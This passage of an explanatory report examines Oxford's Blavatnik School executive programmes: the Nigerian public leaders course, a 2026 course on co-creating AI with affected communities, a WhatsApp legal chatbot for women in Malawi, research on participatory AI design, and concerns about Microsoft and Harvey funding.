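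If Maniam is right, a ministry most needs its own technical staff, which two weeks in Oxford cannot provide. But he also calls hiring and procurement two of the greatest enablers of digital change, and heads of ministries have a lot of influence over both. A permanent secretary who hires five engineers after the course has probably done more for digital government than one who has learned how 5G works. Senior officials' influence over hiring and procurement is the best argument for teaching them technology, and it would justify more time on contracts and recruitment than the published outline suggests.

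### The Nigerian programme

The in-country programme shows most clearly what officials do with the teaching, because many of them finish with a project at work. The first, called the AIG Public Leaders Programme, began in Nigeria in September 2021 with 50 public servants. The School runs it with the Aig-Imoukhuede Foundation, a Nigerian charity that works to improve public services in Africa. The foundation pays for every Nigerian who gets a place, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *In-country Public Leaders Programme*.

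In the standard design, participants start with five half-days of live online classes and then study at their own pace for several weeks. After that, they spend five days together in the host country (in Abuja, for the first group) for lectures, cases and simulations. The course ends with an optional project, in which participants apply what they learned to a real problem in their own organisation. The themes are similar to those taught in Oxford and include digital technology.

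The "in-country" label no longer fits the programme. The fifth group, in 2025, had 72 officials from seven African countries, and Emily Jones and Ciaran Martin led the teaching, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's news item. The programme took six months, including a residential week in Lagos. Applicants that year had to be between 35 and 50 and have at least seven years' experience, according to the Aig-Imoukhuede Foundation's *Apply Now*. In *Foundation, varsity graduate 69 African public sector leaders*, Trust Radio reported 69 participants at the graduation, so nearly everyone who started seems to have finished.

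The project has also become more prominent. Participants in the third group had ten weeks to develop a project, according to *AIG Public Leaders Programme (PLP) Capstone Projects Review Panel* by PSHAN, a Nigerian health organisation whose chief executive was one of the judges. The Aig-Imoukhuede Foundation's *Building Capacity, Creating Impact* says that participants choose the best six projects and an outside panel then picks a winner. The judges come from public service, universities and business.

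At least two of the projects that the School lists as successful were digital. One used technology to get around bottlenecks, and another digitised records to eliminate corruption. The School gives only a one-line title for each, without the agency, cost or results, so readers can't tell whether the second project reduced corruption. Digital records can make it harder to lose a file or alter it unnoticed, but a corrupt official can still enter false information, and a new system can give a different official the chance to take bribes. Judging the project would require comparing complaints, missing files or payments before and after it.

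No independent evaluation of the programme appears to be public. The School's own measures are attendance, funding and whether participants finished their projects on time. The foundation adds that graduates report promotions or wider responsibilities, which is encouraging, but as with the MPP alumni in South Africa, many of these officials might have advanced anyway. Since places are competitive, the foundation could compare graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place, looking at their careers and any reforms they achieved at work.

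## The 2026 course on leading AI projects with affected communities

On 13 August 2026 the Blavatnik School of Government announced an executive course entirely about AI, for people who commission or oversee AI systems but can't build them. It teaches co-creation, which means building a system with the people who will depend on it, starting with the choice of problem. The School's brochure, *Leading AI through co-creation*, gives the dates as 29 November to 4 December. The School does not appear to have confirmed that the course took place, so this account relies only on its plans.

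The course lasts six days and costs £10,250, the same as the Rising programme for senior officials, but it is open to a wider mix of people, including company executives, regulators, aid workers, software architects and technologists from poorer countries. A limited number of scholarships are available for people from civil society. Few groups that represent refugees or abused women could afford the full fee, and without them the class would consist mostly of people who commission AI for others.

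### From datasets to a plan

The course starts with how developers make AI models and datasets. A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model, and somebody has to choose them. Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. If officials write the test questions, the chatbot may do well in the test but fail with claimants, who do not know the official names for things. The head of the ministry can ask who wrote the test questions without knowing how the model works.

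Participants then work out which decisions a leader needs to "understand, question and challenge", according to the school's course page. The page does not list these decisions, but for the benefits chatbot they would probably include which languages it handles, which mistakes would do the most damage and who can switch it off.

The part on bias and harm covers how developers create new datasets and how choices made long before launch affect the results. A model trained on past benefit decisions can repeat their unfairness. Ordinary features can also cause harm. A chatbot that saves conversations is convenient for most people but can endanger someone whose partner reads their phone. Affected people are likely to spot that problem sooner than developers, which is a good reason to ask them before anyone writes the software.

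The course next covers where community input belongs and how leaders can give it real influence. The case studies include projects on legal information, journalism and "information as aid".

Participants also learn to recognise when AI is the wrong tool and to make that case inside an institution. The ministry in the example might do better to put more staff on the phones, but someone has to be willing to say so. This training may be the most valuable part of the week, because by the time a director doubts an AI project, a minister may have announced it and a supplier may be halfway through the contract.

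At the end of the course, participants apply its framework to a current problem in their own organisation and take home a "concrete roadmap". The School mentions no assessment and no later check on whether participants follow the plan. They have a few days for this work, compared with weeks for project development in the Nigerian programme.

### Consultation and authority

The School distinguishes co-creation from consulting people after a product or proposed solution exists. At that stage people can ask for clearer wording or another language, but it is usually too late to say they needed something else.

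The course also covers whether a community has "meaningful authority over decisions", because an organisation can invite people to its first meeting and ignore them at every later one, while using their attendance to make the project look legitimate. A ministry could give claimants this authority through a contract that requires a panel of them to approve the chatbot before launch.

Sara Wahedi, one of the teachers, has a stricter test. In her Blavatnik School of Government profile, *Sara Wahedi*, she describes co-design as "anchored, shared decision-making" and asks at every stage, "if we walked away now, could the community take it forward?" Few projects would pass, because the community would need money, technical staff and the legal right to keep using the software.

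### The teachers and their institute

Wahedi learned this outside a university. She was living in Afghanistan when an explosion hit a hospital where a close friend worked, and she could only find out whether the friend was safe by driving into danger. She then built Ehtesab, a free app that sent security alerts, with an all-Afghan team whose average age was 23. It took three years. Winning people's trust took as much work as writing the code, so the team also used billboards and talked to people in the street. She later took the MPP, where her teachers included the political philosopher Ẹniọlá Ànúolúwapọ́ Ṣóyẹmí and the international lawyer Philippa Webb. Both now teach on the co-creation course with her.

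Webb co-directs the course. The other three teachers are Rebecca Kitteridge, a former deputy head of New Zealand's public service; Thomas Hale, who runs the MPP; and Christopher Stone, who works on justice reform. Of the six, only Wahedi has a background mainly in technology. That suits a course about who makes decisions, but participants may want an engineer present for discussions of datasets.

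The lessons come largely from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which Webb founded with the human rights lawyer Amal Clooney. The institute, a partnership between the School and the Clooney Foundation for Justice, opened in October 2025. According to its *About Us* page, it works on access to justice, legal accountability for cyber attacks, and fair trials in courts that use AI. By January 2026 it had four pilot projects, two of them for women and girls in Malawi.

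### A legal assistant for Malawi

Malawi has fewer than 1,000 lawyers for 22 million people. One in three women there experience physical or sexual violence, and four in ten are coerced into marriage as children, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Access to Justice*. The law formally protects girls, but the first person to hear about an assault is often a teacher, nurse or social worker who does not know what the law allows.

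The Institute's main tool, the Women's Legal Assistant, is a WhatsApp chatbot. A teacher can ask it what the law provides and then use it to reach a lawyer from the Women Lawyers Association of Malawi, who takes the case for free. A second tool helps with protection orders, which courts issue to keep an abuser away. The survivor describes what happened in their own language, the software drafts a sworn statement in the correct legal form, and a lawyer works from the draft.

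In the Clooney Foundation for Justice's *The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice*, Ruth Machizi of the Women Lawyers Association says the project has involved survivors, first responders, female judges and legal experts. First responders also filled in a survey at a meeting in Mulanje, in the south of the country, on 27 August 2025. Wahedi's profile credits the association with driving every element of the process.

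The survey was already about a "first responders' tool", so somebody had chosen the kind of product and its main users by then. By the School's definition, that meeting looks more like consultation than co-creation. The association may well have helped make those choices earlier, but there is no public record of who made them.

*Exploring the opportunities and limitations for artificial intelligence* (Stephens and Nchembi, 2025) gives more detail about how another project in Malawi began. Stephens and Nchembi asked what was causing the backlog of legal aid cases, where a chatbot might help and whether anyone wanted one. Even they were considering AI from the start, which is common because funders tend to pay for AI projects rather than open-ended conversations about what a community needs.

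It is also unclear what the Institute changed after listening to people. The most important choice may be who uses the tool. The Clooney Foundation describes it as a tool for first responders, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Newsletter* (2026) says it is for victims as well. In an article on justice technology in poorer countries, Thomson Reuters warns that imported tools often assume a degree of privacy that users don't have, for example when a partner controls a woman's phone. Having a nurse use the tool instead would reduce that risk, but it would leave a woman who doesn't trust the nurse without help. Survivors in Malawi may have had strong views on this, and an account of what they asked for would make an excellent case for the course.

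No results appear to be public either, such as how often the chatbot answers correctly or how many women have found a lawyer through it. In May 2026, AI Week's conference talk listing *Harnessing AI to Advance Justice* (2026) still included the chatbot among the tools the Institute "is building". The Institute had planned to present its lessons from Southern Africa that month at RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, but the organisers cancelled the event, according to ASML (2026), a Harvard research lab that was also due to attend. In September, Nyasa Times' *Clooney announces law scholarships for Malawian girls* (2026) reported that a new legal fellow at the University of Malawi would help develop the foundation's AI tools.

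That month the project also expanded into Malawi's Directorate of Public Prosecutions, which has 32 prosecutors for the whole country. The foundation, Microsoft and the Institute are giving the directorate's unit for gender-based violence and child crimes new computers, internet access, a case-management system and AI tools, according to Nyasa Times' *Malawi has 32 prosecutors for 22 million people. Clooney wants to help* (2026). This makes sense because a chatbot that helps more women report crimes will achieve little if their cases wait years for a prosecutor.

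### Does early involvement decide success?

The School claims in its brochure, without citing a study, that AI projects "succeed or fail" according to whether communities helped shape them from the outset. On the course page, it more cautiously calls co-creation "a critical part of the answer". Testing the stronger claim would require comparing similar projects that did and did not involve communities early. The Malawi tools are unfinished, so they cannot yet be used to settle the question.

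Some research supports involving affected people. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with an American charity that matches surplus food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a model of how they would allocate the food, and the system combined their models by a vote. The researchers found that this made the process fairer and improved the distribution of the food. The participants had real authority, since their votes determined the allocation rule. But the study covered only one charity, and the researchers were evaluating their own method.

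Evidence from tools closer to the Malawi chatbot is thinner. *A design justice approach to developing* (2024) draws on building a chatbot about image-based sexual abuse, and argues for applying feminist principles to its design, content and evaluation. The paper covers only that chatbot and has nothing to compare it against. Thomson Reuters describes Dada Wakili, a Tanzanian legal chatbot that followed more than ten years of fieldwork and works by text message as well as WhatsApp. This example supports knowing users well, but developers can do that without giving users a say in decisions.

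Kanksshi Agarwal, a student at the School, makes the best argument against the brochure's claim in *AI and access to justice*. The piece describes a summer placement with the Clooney Foundation and a policy report that applied game theory to Malawi's justice system. Victims face stigma and high costs, frontline staff have little capacity and the courts are congested, so silence and delay are rational for everyone. Agarwal concludes that in such places "technology that doesn't change incentives doesn't change outcomes", and recommends simple tools such as voice calls and text reminders, along with a system that shows who is holding up each case.

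Agarwal's argument is theoretical, and nobody has tried the scheme in Malawi's courts, but the argument identifies a way for a co-created tool to fail. Survivors could help design every screen of a chatbot and then find that the police ignore their complaints. But survivors probably know this about the police already, and would say so if asked before anyone chose to build a chatbot. So Agarwal's point counts against the claim that involvement alone determines whether a tool succeeds, but it is also a reason to involve people early.

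Early involvement isn't strictly necessary either. The Malawi chatbot runs on WhatsApp, which became popular across Africa without African communities helping to design it.

A different criticism is that most participation gives people no power. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, about American city planning, ranks participation on eight rungs and classes consultation as "tokenism" because officials can listen and then do as they like. AI projects seem to have the same problem. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on limited questions and rarely gave them control over the system. To its credit, the course addresses this criticism directly, but learning a framework in a week won't make directors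 give up their power to overrule participants.

### The part of AI governance it covers

The course covers the design, purchase and use of AI in services. The brochure refers to the EU's AI Act, which requires risk management and human oversight for high-risk systems, and to the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. Participants learn to turn words such as "human-centric" into rules for buying a system and checks on how it works in practice.

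The outline does not list risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the help they could give cyber attackers or the difficulty of controlling systems that act on their own. The School studies one such risk, the theft of AI systems, in a separate research programme. A six-day course cannot cover everything, and learning about procurement is more useful to the head of a housing agency than learning about laboratory security.

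Many chatbots for public services run on a general-purpose model trained by a large company. People in Mulanje can help decide which questions such a chatbot should answer and when it should refer someone to a lawyer, but they have no say in how the company trains the model or when it replaces it. A leader who promises a community control over an AI system should know these limits.

### Microsoft, Harvey and the question of influence

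Microsoft helps pay for the course and for some of the projects that participants study. It also gave the Institute, which supplies the lessons, its first multi-year funding. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab provides technical help with the Institute's tools. The course teaches people how to buy AI and when not to, and Microsoft sells AI and cloud services to governments.

Under a partnership that Harvey (2026) announced on 23 February, the legal AI company gives the School's students and staff access to its platform and training in how to use it. Harvey calls this its first collaboration with a leading public policy school. Neither side mentions any payment. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Harvey Partners With Six Law Schools* reports that Harvey's programme for law schools also supports "the co-creation of AI curricula", which involves the company selling the product in designing the teaching. Nothing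 in the School's announcement suggests that Harvey has a role in its curriculum.

Critics of such funding worry more about the habits it creates than about open interference. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and argue that it can influence which questions academics ask. In a course like this one, a teacher might choose a case where a Microsoft tool worked over one where it failed, without anyone at Microsoft asking. Students who train on Harvey's platform may also prefer it later, when they are signing contracts themselves.

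However, there is a good case for taking the money. The Women Lawyers Association could hardly pay Microsoft's engineers itself, and students can judge a legal AI tool better after using one. The course also teaches when to reject AI, which a company that sells AI would be unlikely to fund if it wanted only customers.

The University of Oxford has a committee that reviews large donations and research funding, and the university says donors have no influence over the teaching they fund. This should stop Microsoft from dictating the syllabus, but it does less to stop a teacher from avoiding an awkward case to keep a funder happy. The School thanks Microsoft on the course page but does not give the amount or terms of the funding. Publishing both would be easy, and students learning what to ask of an AI supplier could start by examining the funding agreement.
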